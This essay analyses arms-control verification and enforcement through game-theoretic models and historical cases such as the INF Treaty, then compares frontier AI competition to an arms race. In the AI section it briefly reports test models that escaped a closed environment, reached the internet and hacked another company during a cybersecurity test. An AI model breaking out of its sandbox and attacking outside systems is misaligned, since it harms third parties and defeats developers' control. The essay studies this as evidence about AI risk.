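Here *λ* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the watching state detects one that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the total saving from the deal, which is the largest reward it can offer. *G* is what the cheat gains from the new arms, and *k* is the cost of building them. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

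Suppose *λ* is 0.2, *S* is 10, *G* is 30 and *k* is 1. Cheating is not worthwhile if the watching state would detect at least 37.5 per cent of violations. If the new arms are worth 50 instead of 30, perhaps because other states have so few, the required rate rises to 87.5 per cent. This is why Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of 100 nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a limit of zero.

Their second condition is that the watching state must not prefer attacking to keeping the deal. Suppose a deal can be worth at most 48 to the watching state, and an attack is worth 44 when that state detects 30 per cent of violations through spying alone. If every further 10 percentage points of detection also reveal enough about the inspected state's bases to make an attack worth 1 more, the inspected state is safe only up to a detection rate of 70 per cent. An agreement that needs a detection rate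 of 37.5 per cent to deter cheating can therefore work, but one that needs 87.5 per cent cannot, because that much openness would make attacking the better option.

Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspection revealed nothing useful to an attacker, a deal would always be possible, however fast a cheating state could arm. With perfect detection, the monitoring state would be no worse off than without an agreement. This argument is convincing for a promise not to build new weapons. But after a deep reduction, a state has scrapped some of its existing weapons and would have to respond from a smaller force. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results hold when both sides can arm.

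### The evidence from past negotiations

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three long contests:

- **Iraq after 1991.** Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. American analysts had missed much of an earlier biological weapons programme until his son-in-law defected. They took the lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment, and the United States invaded in 2003.
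- **The great powers between the world wars.** France wanted inspections to make sure that Germany stayed weaker. Britain resisted them because it was afraid of exposing its own weaknesses. The powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.
- **The superpowers in the Cold War.** Most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. The treaty of 1987 on intermediate-range missiles included intrusive inspections, and the two governments signed it once they judged the risk of exposure to be mild.

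These contests account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Coe and Vaynman infer from this that the conflict between openness and security is responsible for a substantial part of all failures to control arms. But the figure measures the size of the contests, not how much spending an agreement would have prevented if inspection had been safe. Coe and Vaynman also chose the cases for variety rather than as a representative sample. At Geneva in the 1930s, Britain's wish to keep bombers for use in its colonies and France's wish for a promise of help were separate obstacles to an agreement.

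Governments may also complain about verification when they do not want an agreement at all. According to SIPRI, President Nixon's chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, later reported that Nixon had told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed a ban on missiles with several warheads. Nixon must have known that Moscow would refuse. Inspection may therefore appear from the records of such talks to have been the real problem more often than it was. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that rivals need to be willing to strike a deal before anyone can usefully work out how to verify it. Vaynman's later work gives politics a larger role. Her 2026 book, introduced in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

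### Weapons that look like civilian goods

Nearly every military technology also has a civilian use, but governments have still agreed to limit rockets, aircraft and nuclear materials. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe ask why some of these technologies are easier to limit than others. They consider how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is embedded in both the armed forces and the civilian economy.

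If military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, inspectors have to examine them closely to detect a violation. If the technology is also used throughout the armed forces and industry, close examination exposes many other secrets, and an inspection limited enough to protect those secrets may miss violations. A battleship causes neither problem, because it is easy to tell from a civilian ship and can be inspected in harbour without revealing much else. Software for cyber attacks causes both problems, and data centres that train AI might too.

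A general cut in military spending covers both technologies that are easy to verify and ones that are hard to verify. Governments that wanted to cheat would probably move money to the hard ones. For example, they could spend the savings from a smaller fleet on military software that no satellite can see and that looks much like a commercial product.

### How to inspect without exposing too much

One reply to Coe and Vaynman is to limit what inspectors learn. New START did this by allowing warheads to be covered during inspections. Britain and Norway had already tested a more ambitious method for warheads awaiting dismantlement, in which a detector measures the radiation from a closed container and shows only whether it matches the owner's declaration. In the numerical example above, halving what each inspection reveals would leave an attack worth less than the deal even at a detection rate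 of 87.5 per cent. The host still has to convince the inspectors that the device gives accurate results, and the inspectors have to convince the host that it is not secretly recording the data.

Satellites can monitor a rival's weapons without access to its territory. From 1946 to 1970 the United States insisted on some form of on-site inspection, and the Soviet Union usually called it an excuse for espionage, according to a history released by the NRO, the American spy-satellite agency. Satellites let the two countries limit missiles in 1972 without settling that argument. States can also make satellite monitoring easier, for example by leaving dismantled bombers in the open. SIPRI's *Verification* finds that such cooperative measures add a good deal to compliance, but is more doubtful about on-site inspection. A state that knows when a satellite will pass can still avoid detection by stopping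 work until it has gone.

Verification by photograph also depends on interpreters whom others trust. During the SALT I talks, a member of the White House staff had to produce estimates of Soviet submarine production that would make the Soviet proposals look moderate. He later described this as falsifying intelligence. A rival could fully comply with an agreement and still fail to convince others that the photographs showed compliance.

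Inspectors from neutral countries or an international organisation might seem less threatening than a rival's officers, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has long checked civilian nuclear plants in this way. But they can protect the inspected state only if they do not pass on what they see, and a state with powerful enemies has reason to doubt that they will keep quiet. In Iraq, American intelligence used the UN inspection team as cover for eavesdropping.

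A neutral auditor could verify budget cuts by reading the accounts in confidence and publishing only whether spending had fallen by the agreed percentage. This would protect the details, but the auditor would miss any spending left out of the accounts. Other governments could compare the result with what they can count from outside, such as ships, aircraft and bases. If a state reported a 10% cut every year while its shipyards launched more warships than before, those governments would have grounds to ask for an explanation.

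## What keeps a rival to the agreement

If the explanation is unconvincing, the other governments have to decide what to do next. No court can order a state to scrap its weapons. In "After Detection—What?", published in Foreign Affairs in January 1961, the RAND researcher Fred Iklé complained that people debating disarmament focused on detecting violations and said little about what should follow. He argued that a government that expects to be caught may still cheat if it thinks it can discourage, get around or absorb its rivals' response.

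Iklé, who later ran the American government's arms control agency, expected little from most responses to a violation. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reports that he thought world opinion was weak because people forget quickly. He expected sanctions to affect cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and he thought the injured state might drop them to protect policies it cared about more. Britain had done something similar after Hitler announced in March 1935 that he was bringing back conscription, which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. It still signed a naval agreement with him that June.

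*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960) distinguishes military responses that return both sides to where they would be without an agreement from responses that go further. Restoration may deter very little, because a state that cheats gains if nobody responds and otherwise ends up where it started. Iklé therefore wanted the injured state to be ready to arm beyond the old level. He called this a "double sacrifice", because the state would have to pay for more arms and risk a more intense arms race.

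### A game in which cheating ends the agreement

A simple game shows when the threat of restoration is enough. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real rivals. Two sides dispute a prize worth 100 every year. Each unit of arms costs 1 and lasts one year, and the sides divide the prize in proportion to their arms, as in the ratio form with *m* = 1. A side with *x* units that faces *y* units nets

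100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

A side gains by buying more arms until one more unit adds only as much to its winnings as it costs, which happens when 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. The best reply to *y* is therefore *x* = 10√*y* − *y*. Without an agreement, each side buys 25 units, because that is the best reply to the other's 25. Each then receives half the prize and nets 50 − 25 = 25.

If both halve their arms to 12.5, each still receives 50 and nets 37.5. But if one side stays at 12.5, the other does best with about 22.9 units. By secretly arming to that level, it takes 65 per cent of the prize and nets 41.8 until its rival responds.

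Suppose the other side answers after one year, and both go back to 25 units for good. Let *C* be the yearly payoff from keeping the agreement, *D* the payoff from cheating and *N* the payoff without an agreement. Let *δ* be the weight a government puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

*C*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *D* + *δN*/(1 − *δ*), which is the same as *δ* ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *N*)

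For the 50 per cent cut, the required weight is (41.8 − 37.5)/(41.8 − 25), or 0.26. If detection takes five years, the cheat collects *D* five times and *δ*⁵ replaces *δ* in the second inequality. The required weight then rises to the fifth root of 0.26, or 0.76.

| Cut by both sides | Each nets if both comply | Cheat nets | Victim nets | Weight needed, detection after one year | Weight needed, detection after five years |
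|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 27.5 | 27.6 | 24.9 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 50 per cent | 37.5 | 41.8 | 22.9 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| 90 per cent | 47.5 | 70.9 | 13.3 | 0.51 | 0.87 |

A government that discounts the future by 5 per cent a year has a weight of about 0.95, which is enough to keep it to the agreement in every case in the table. But the weight also depends on how likely the agreement is to last. If a government values next year at 0.9 of this year and sees a one in five chance each year that the agreement will collapse anyway, its weight falls to 0.72. It would then cheat on the 50 per cent cut if detection took five years.

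Restoration deters cheating here because a government that cheats loses the savings from the agreement, which are worth 12.5 a year after a 50 per cent cut. Iklé's objection applies to a government that does not value those savings, or that expects to make a permanent gain before anyone responds.

A punishment that goes beyond restoration would deter cheating more. If the injured side bought 50 units a year instead of 25, the cheat could net no more than 8.6. This threat would reduce the weight needed for a 90 per cent cut from 0.51 to 0.38. However, the injured side would net only 20.7 a year instead of 25, so it would be tempted to abandon the punishment, and the cheat might count on that.

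Milder punishments can also work. For a 50 per cent cut, a single year back at 25 units is enough to deter cheating if both sides' weight is at least 0.34, and the agreement can resume after that year. For a 90 per cent cut, one year is never enough, because the cheat gains 23.4 and loses only 22.5 from a year of punishment.

Inspection can make cheating less profitable as well as easier to detect. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) includes both effects in its framework. Hidden forces are expensive because they need secret factories and cannot train in the open. In the game, if concealment doubles the cost of each extra unit, cheating on a 50 per cent cut is no longer worthwhile, even for a year. After a 90 per cent cut, concealment would have to raise the cost tenfold to have the same effect.

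The agreement also has to survive years when the stakes are unusually high. If the prize doubles to 200 for one year, perhaps because a disputed oilfield has become more valuable, cheating on the 50 per cent cut brings a gain of 25 that year instead of 4.3, and the required weight rises to 0.67. Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023) find in *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* that rivals facing such changes may have to allow more arms when the stakes rise to keep the peace. A treaty that allows a temporary, agreed increase in arms might therefore last longer than one with a fixed limit.

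### Why zero arms is unstable

As cuts approach 100 per cent, the amount of arms a cheat has to buy approaches zero. In a single round, two unarmed sides would not stay unarmed because, as Hirshleifer objected, whichever side gets the first weapon wins the whole prize. In the repeated game, the threat of retaliation can still keep them disarmed. The cheat gains almost 50 in the first year and loses 25 in every later year, so a weight of just over 0.67 on the next year's payoff, relative to this year's, would be enough to deter cheating.

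That result requires the victim to lose the whole prize one year and buy 25 units the next. If the prize is the victim's own territory, the victim may have no government or factories left to respond with.

Even in the difference form, two unarmed rivals will both stay unarmed only if neither values the prize too highly. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side buys about 66 units of arms, while the second buys none and keeps about 7 per cent of the prize.

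### When the victim cannot answer

James Fearon objects to repeated games of this kind because they leave out war. In *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon, 2011), arms accumulate from one period to the next, and either state may attack at any time. An attacker with at least *m* times as many arms as its rival wins and eliminates it. (This *m* is not the exponent in the ratio form.) Threatening to rearm after a violation cannot deter a rival if the violation would let it win at once.

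Each state in the model can build one unit per period before the other reacts. Two equal states with *a* units each are safe from such a move if *a* + 1 is less than *ma*, so each needs more than 1/(*m* − 1) units.

| Advantage an attacker needs | Smallest stable level for each side |
|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 3 |
| 1.25 to 1 | 5 |
| 1.1 to 1 | 11 |

The same reasoning applies to a breakout, in which one side secretly or suddenly exceeds the agreed limits to gain an advantage before others respond. Suppose two rivals have equal forces, an attacker needs 1.5 times as many tanks as the defender to win, and a cheater can add 100 tanks before its rival responds. Each side then needs more than 200 tanks to be safe from a breakout. The rivals could safely cut from 1,000 tanks each to 500, since a cheater would have only 600 against 500. At 150 each, a cheater would have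 250 against 150, enough to win. If better monitoring allowed a rival to respond after 50 new tanks, any level above 100 would be safe.

To be safe, a state needs to detect a breakout early enough to act before it loses its position. The time between detection and that loss is its response window. A short window is less dangerous if the state has a reserve army that can assemble in a week or a tank factory that is still running.

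Fearon concludes that an agreement cannot keep arms below the smallest stable level, but it can help states come down to that level. In one of his examples, two states have four units of arms each after some change has made three each sufficient. Neither can safely drop to three alone, because the other would attack with its four-to-three advantage, but both can drop together.

Fearon later added disputes whose settlement depends on how well each state is armed. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018), states can limit military competition only as far as a "war constraint" allows. Spending on deterrence makes peace less attractive to the state that pays for it, so its rival needs more arms to deter it. A joint cut should weaken this feedback because it makes peace cheaper for both.

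Patience usually helps rivals stay disarmed, but Caro-Burnett and colleagues find that it can have the opposite effect when one state might eliminate the other. Their states divide a resource under the same ratio form, and patient ones can stay disarmed if a defeated rival always returns. If the victor can sometimes eliminate its rival forever, patience makes disarmed peace harder to sustain, because a patient state puts more value on a future without a rival. If defeated states eventually recover, peace and conflict may alternate.

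The danger is greatest when attack is easy. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024), states also choose their arms in a repeated game, and a shift from extreme defensive to extreme offensive advantage moves them out of a peaceful equilibrium. Most states today are harder to eliminate than the states in these models, especially if they have nuclear weapons that would survive an attack. Fearon's objection is therefore strong against near-total disarmament but much weaker against a 10% cut by rivals with large armies.

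### Making arms less useful

Instead of agreeing not to buy arms that would benefit them, states could reduce the benefit. In *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2018), two sides divide their resources between arms and ordinary production, and part of what they produce is open to dispute. Because they cannot sign binding contracts on arms, and each side's share of the disputed output depends on its strength, each has to arm even if they settle peacefully.

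Suppose each side has resources of 50. If everything they produce is open to dispute, each spends 25 on arms and ends up with 25. If half of what each produces is secure, perhaps behind a border that both accept, each spends 12.5 and ends up with 37.5. The 50 per cent cut in the repeated game gives the same figures, but here neither side has a reason to cheat. A settled border may therefore do as much as an arms treaty. Such a border is less attractive to a side with under a quarter of the combined resources, which does better when more of its rival's wealth is open to dispute.

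Being able to make commitments does not always help. When both sides arm first and then choose between war and settlement, war's destructiveness gives them a reason to settle. But a richer side that can commit to war before anyone arms may prefer to do so. In the model, the victor ruins part of what it seizes, so the poorer side has less to gain from winning and buys fewer arms than it would under a settlement. The richer side benefits from this only if war is not very destructive overall, so nuclear powers are unlikely to make this choice. *Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2020) finds, in a related model, that unarmed peace is possible in some conditions, but that very unequal resources lead to war.

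### Who responds when there are many parties

The games have two players, so the victim of a violation always knows that it must respond. Roberts points out that a violation of a wider agreement may threaten only a few of its members. Middle Eastern states showed little interest when North Korea violated the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian states showed little interest when Iraq did. If Algeria broke a worldwide agreement to cut military budgets, Morocco would have a strong reason to respond, but Japan would not.

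Other governments also have to believe the accusation. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Many American allies came to doubt that the United States could be trusted with evidence. Roberts adds that some governments may find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in sanctions.

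Even so, Iklé was sometimes too pessimistic. One of the four cases in NIPP's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* is a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which American satellites spotted in 1983. The 1972 treaty on missile defence allowed such radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards. The United States refused to complete a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The threat to withhold better relations and further agreements worked because Gorbachev by then wanted both.

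### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty tested both halves of Iklé's problem. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing older missiles aimed at Europe with the SS-20, which was mobile and carried three warheads. NATO decided in 1979 to deploy American missiles in response while offering talks. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that neither side have any such missiles. The Soviet Union, which already had hundreds, refused and left the talks when the American missiles arrived in 1983.

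Gorbachev accepted zero four years later. The treaty he and Reagan signed in December 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By the 1991 deadline, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty in effect set a common ceiling of zero, so the Soviet Union, which had the larger arsenal, destroyed more than twice as many.

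Inspectors checked the initial lists, watched the destruction and made short-notice visits for thirteen years. They were also stationed outside a missile factory in each country. A complete ban made some of this work easier, since a single banned missile was proof of a violation. The ban also did not create the instability that Hirshleifer described. Both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles could not have given either a decisive advantage.

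The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied it and eventually said the missile's range was 480 km, just under the limit. Russia also accused the United States of violations, mainly because launchers at an American missile defence base in Romania could, in its view, fire cruise missiles.

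The treaty had a Special Verification Commission for such disputes, which met in 2016 and 2017 without settling this one. The United States restricted exports to two Russian companies and began research on a missile of its own. NATO's members declared Russia in violation in December 2018. The United States then gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

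Ending the treaty was the kind of restoration Iklé thought would deter little. It freed the United States to build the banned missiles, but Russia had already deployed its own. The savings also mattered less to both governments than before, because neither was racing only against the other. China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles in the banned range. Russian leaders had complained since the 2000s that their neighbours could have such weapons and Russia could not, and American officials cited China as a further reason to leave.

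Russia offered not to deploy missiles of this range where the United States had none. NATO dismissed the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine, and in August 2025 it declared that it no longer felt bound by its offer. The treaty nevertheless removed an entire class of missiles from Europe for about a quarter of a century.

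### The unverified cuts of 1991

Rivals have also made large cuts without a treaty. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships, and he asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. The strategic weapons treaty that Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991 had taken nine years to negotiate.

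Neither side inspected the other's cuts or received a list of what remained. The reductions were clearly very large. Estimates of the Soviet stock of short-range nuclear weapons in 1991 range from 12,000 to almost 22,000, while Russia probably has between 1,000 and 2,000 today. But American officials have repeatedly said that Russia did not keep all its promises, and without an agreed baseline it is hard to prove whether they are right.

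These cuts are weak evidence that reciprocity can enforce an agreement, because both sides had other reasons to make them. The Warsaw Pact had just dissolved, so many of the American weapons would have exploded on countries that were no longer enemies. A failed coup in Moscow that August had raised fears that the Soviet government might lose control of its warheads. Bush would have wanted to withdraw most of the American weapons even if Gorbachev had done nothing. The initiatives do show that rivals can cut weapons much faster when each is willing to go first.

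### Small steps that a state can take back

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for going first in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. A state announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule whether or not the rival has promised anything, and invites a response that it can check. It keeps taking such steps for a while, makes larger ones if the rival responds, and replies in a limited way to any attempt to exploit them. Throughout, it keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate against an attack.

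President Kennedy's diplomacy in 1963 resembled this plan. On 10 June he announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and within two months the two governments had agreed on a direct communications link and signed the partial test ban. At the end of the year they also coordinated modest budget reductions. However, the two governments had been negotiating about tests since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both, so Kennedy's announcement may only have sped up agreements that both already wanted.

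The repeated game supports starting with small cuts. A government needs to give the next year a weight of only 0.01 to keep to a 2 per cent cut, and a state loses almost nothing if its rival cheats. Small cuts also make it safer to go first. In Fearon's example, a state that cut from four units to three on its own would invite an attack. If states could give up fractions of a unit and the other numbers stayed the same, it could cut by a tenth and its rival would still gain nothing by building another unit and attacking.

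But small steps do not make a deep cut easier to keep once states have reached it. Rivals that halve their arms over ten years eventually face the same temptation to cheat as rivals that halve them at once. They have more experience of each other by then, but a patient cheat could comply until the final steps.

A small step also reveals little about a state's intentions, because a greedy state might give up a few old tanks to encourage its rival to disarm. Gorbachev's cut of 500,000 soldiers in 1988 was more convincing because a government planning to attack would hardly have made it. Storing tanks is less risky for a state than scrapping them because it can use them again, but that also makes storage less reassuring to its rival.

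The Nobel laureates' yearly cuts of 2 per cent could work in this way if each government made its next cut only after checking that the other had made its last one. If the United States cut twice before discovering that China had not cut at all, the ratio of American to Chinese military spending would fall from 2.84, its level in 2025, to 2.73. The United States could restore its budget the following year, although any ships it had put off ordering would arrive late.

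## How far AI competition resembles an arms race

A joint cut works best on weapons that states buy mainly because their rivals do. Many politicians and executives now describe competition in artificial intelligence (AI) as an arms race. If they are right, rivals in AI might also be able to slow down together without losing ground to each other. But AI differs from warships and missiles in ways that change what rivals would give up in a joint slowdown and what it would achieve.

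The competition is over frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time. Several companies that build it hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the mental work people do, and later superintelligence, which would far exceed people at nearly all of it. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so claims about what one would do are forecasts.

### Five points of comparison

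| | Military competition | Competition in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who competes | Mostly states | Companies as well as states |
| Value apart from the rivalry | Small | Large |
| How long a lead lasts | Usually until the rival builds more | Disputed, and some expect a permanent lead |
| How fast knowledge spreads | Slowly, and rivals still have to build the weapons | Quickly for methods, more slowly for advanced chips |
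| Danger to the owner | Mainly accidents and escalation | Also loss of control over the system itself |

Governments decide how many tanks to buy, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta decide from day to day how fast to develop AI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes overlapping races among states, firms and researchers. An American company may worry more about another American company than about a Chinese one, so a truce between Washington and Beijing would not remove its reason to hurry. For a truce to slow development, each government would have to hold back its own companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, though few could afford the computing power that frontier systems need.

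When two rivals each scrap half their tanks, neither loses much else. A joint slowdown in AI would also delay medicines, software and other things that people want. Abraham and colleagues cite forecasts that put the benefits of AI as high as $25.6 trillion a year. Customers already pay for these systems, and Anthropic had two profitable quarters in a row by September 2026, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). The premise that all rivals can save money without losing anything is therefore weaker for AI than for arms.

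A lead in weapons usually lasts until the rival builds more of them. Some people expect a lead in AI to become permanent, because the first state with a superintelligence could dominate all the others. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that such dominance would require a sudden leap in military capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. The new system would also have to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. Nothing so far shows that AI can do either.

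Knowledge about AI spreads faster than battleships did. A company can train its model on the answers of a rival's model, a technique called distillation. Anthropic argues in its scenarios for 2028 that the American lead may not last unless the government restricts China's access to advanced chips and disrupts distillation. A lead that others can copy is worth less, which should weaken the urge to race. But fast copying also gives a leader more to lose by slowing down alone, and it means an agreement would eventually have to include more parties.

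Nuclear weapons also endanger their owners, since an accident or a false alarm could start a war. With AI, developers may also lose control of the system itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a closed environment, reached the internet and hacked another company, as Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The models were taking a cybersecurity test and had concluded that the company, Hugging Face, might hold the answers, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The incident is good evidence that developers can lose control of experimental systems, but because it did little damage, it is much weaker evidence that a future system could threaten a whole country.

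### How a shared danger changes the case for restraint

When two rivals halve their arms, the main gain is the money they save. Slowing an AI race might also reduce a danger to both. Suppose each rival spends 10 a year on frontier AI, and racing at this speed creates a 15 per cent chance of a disaster in which each would lose 200. If both halve their spending and the chance falls to 5 per cent, each spends 5 less and its expected loss falls by 20, while neither gains an advantage over the other.

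Suppose the slowdown also delays products worth 12 to each side. Counting only money, both sides would be 7 worse off and should refuse, but counting the lower risk as well, they would be 13 better off overall. The case for a joint AI slowdown may therefore depend almost entirely on the shared danger, whereas a joint arms cut can be worthwhile for the savings alone.

The example assumes that slower development is safer, which depends on what developers do with the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He believes that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, but no experiment has tested this. If safety research made no progress in that time, a slowdown would only postpone the disaster.

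### Racing to the Precipice

Most models of the AI race build on *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016). In that model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and every loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates these payoffs.

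Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can overtake by choosing safety just below *s* − Δ, for an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. Accepting defeat gives it an expected payoff of (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore overtakes whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can win only by keeping safety at or below that level.

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If *e* is 0.5, the chance falls to 60 per cent. If *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader chooses to be completely safe. These figures only illustrate how the model works and are not estimates of any real risk.

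Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams may take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which secrecy about capabilities is harmful because it makes it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The two results are compatible because a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to rush, but teams that have agreed to slow down need to see that the others are doing so.

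In the 2016 model, disaster is no worse than losing to a complete enemy, since both are worth 0. Whether states rank the two outcomes this way largely determines which game they are playing.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat the race between two states as a prisoner's dilemma, the game in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does. Each state's payoff is

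*U* = *m*₁ − *ψm*₂

where *m*₁ is its own AI capability, *m*₂ is its rival's, and *ψ* measures the rivalry between them. Safety work slows progress, so each state cuts it to the minimum. The payoff leaves out the danger of uncontrolled AI, because Catalini and colleagues expect states to fear immediate defeat more than a disaster that may come later.

Without that danger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the rivalry is strong. Suppose a careful state reaches a capability of 8 and a hasty one reaches 10. If *ψ* is 2, both get −8 when both are careful and −10 when both are hasty. Each still hurries, because a state that is hasty while the other is careful gets −6. If *ψ* is 0.5, both get 4 when careful and 5 when hasty, so both gain from racing and there is no dilemma. If the rivalry is moderate, the race can harm them only through the danger that the formula omits.

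Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include it. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause until they can build it safely. A state that wins safely gets 1, a state that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe costs both of them *C*, which can be much larger than 1. A state with safety level *s*, facing a rival with safety level *r*, can expect

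*P*(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + *P*(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

Safety is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time. The chances of winning follow the difference form of the contest success function. In the table, the two states are equally capable and the winner takes everything (*W* = 1). A state that races against one that pauses wins 82 per cent of the time at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plot.

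| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Both pause | Races alone | Pauses alone | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

The rows differ only in the loss from a catastrophe, measured relative to the value of a safe victory. When the loss is 1, each state races whatever the other does. When it is 5, each prefers to pause if the other pauses but still races if the other races, as in a stag hunt. When it is 10, each does better to pause even if the other races. The best choice changes at losses of about 1.6 and 8.9, and a smaller prize for the winner lowers both thresholds.

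The result depends on the generous assumptions that a mutual pause removes the danger completely and that one state still wins safely in the end. The 15 per cent figure comes from surveys of AI researchers, who have no past superintelligences to learn from. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly recognise the cost of losing control. They cite opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and President Biden's AI safety order of the same year. The polls are evidence of public concern but do not show that a government would give up a lead. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

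A clear lead changes the result. Suppose one state is ahead by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing. At costs between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the other state races. Above 3.6 both pause, whereas equal rivals are certain to do so only above 8.9. A safe lead thus makes it easier for the leader to hold back, but may tempt the other side to take risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links falling behind to unsafe choices among human volunteers, though their behaviour in an idealised race is weak evidence of how governments would act.

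### Does it help to hold back alone?

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses while its rival races lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 12, because the pausing state might still win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes instead that one side's waiting does not affect the danger, and concludes that even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe would not stop either side from racing.

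The paper compares this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that waits survives. Let π be the chance that a first strike succeeds, *I* its cost and *D* the damage if it fails. The prize that would make a first strike worthwhile is then

*V* = [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π

If π is 0.9 and *I* is 10, raising *D* from 100 to 1,000 raises the necessary prize from 22 to 122, so a more destructive war is easier to deter. But in the AI race, a state that waits faces the same disaster from its rival's system, so the damage counts equally against racing and waiting and does not affect the choice between them.

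This reasoning is convincing for a state that is sure its rival will go ahead. If pausing alone did nothing in the earlier example, the game in the last row of the table would become a stag hunt, in which neither state would pause while its rival raced, but each would do best to pause if it expected the other to pause. The argument is therefore much stronger against holding back alone than against holding back together.

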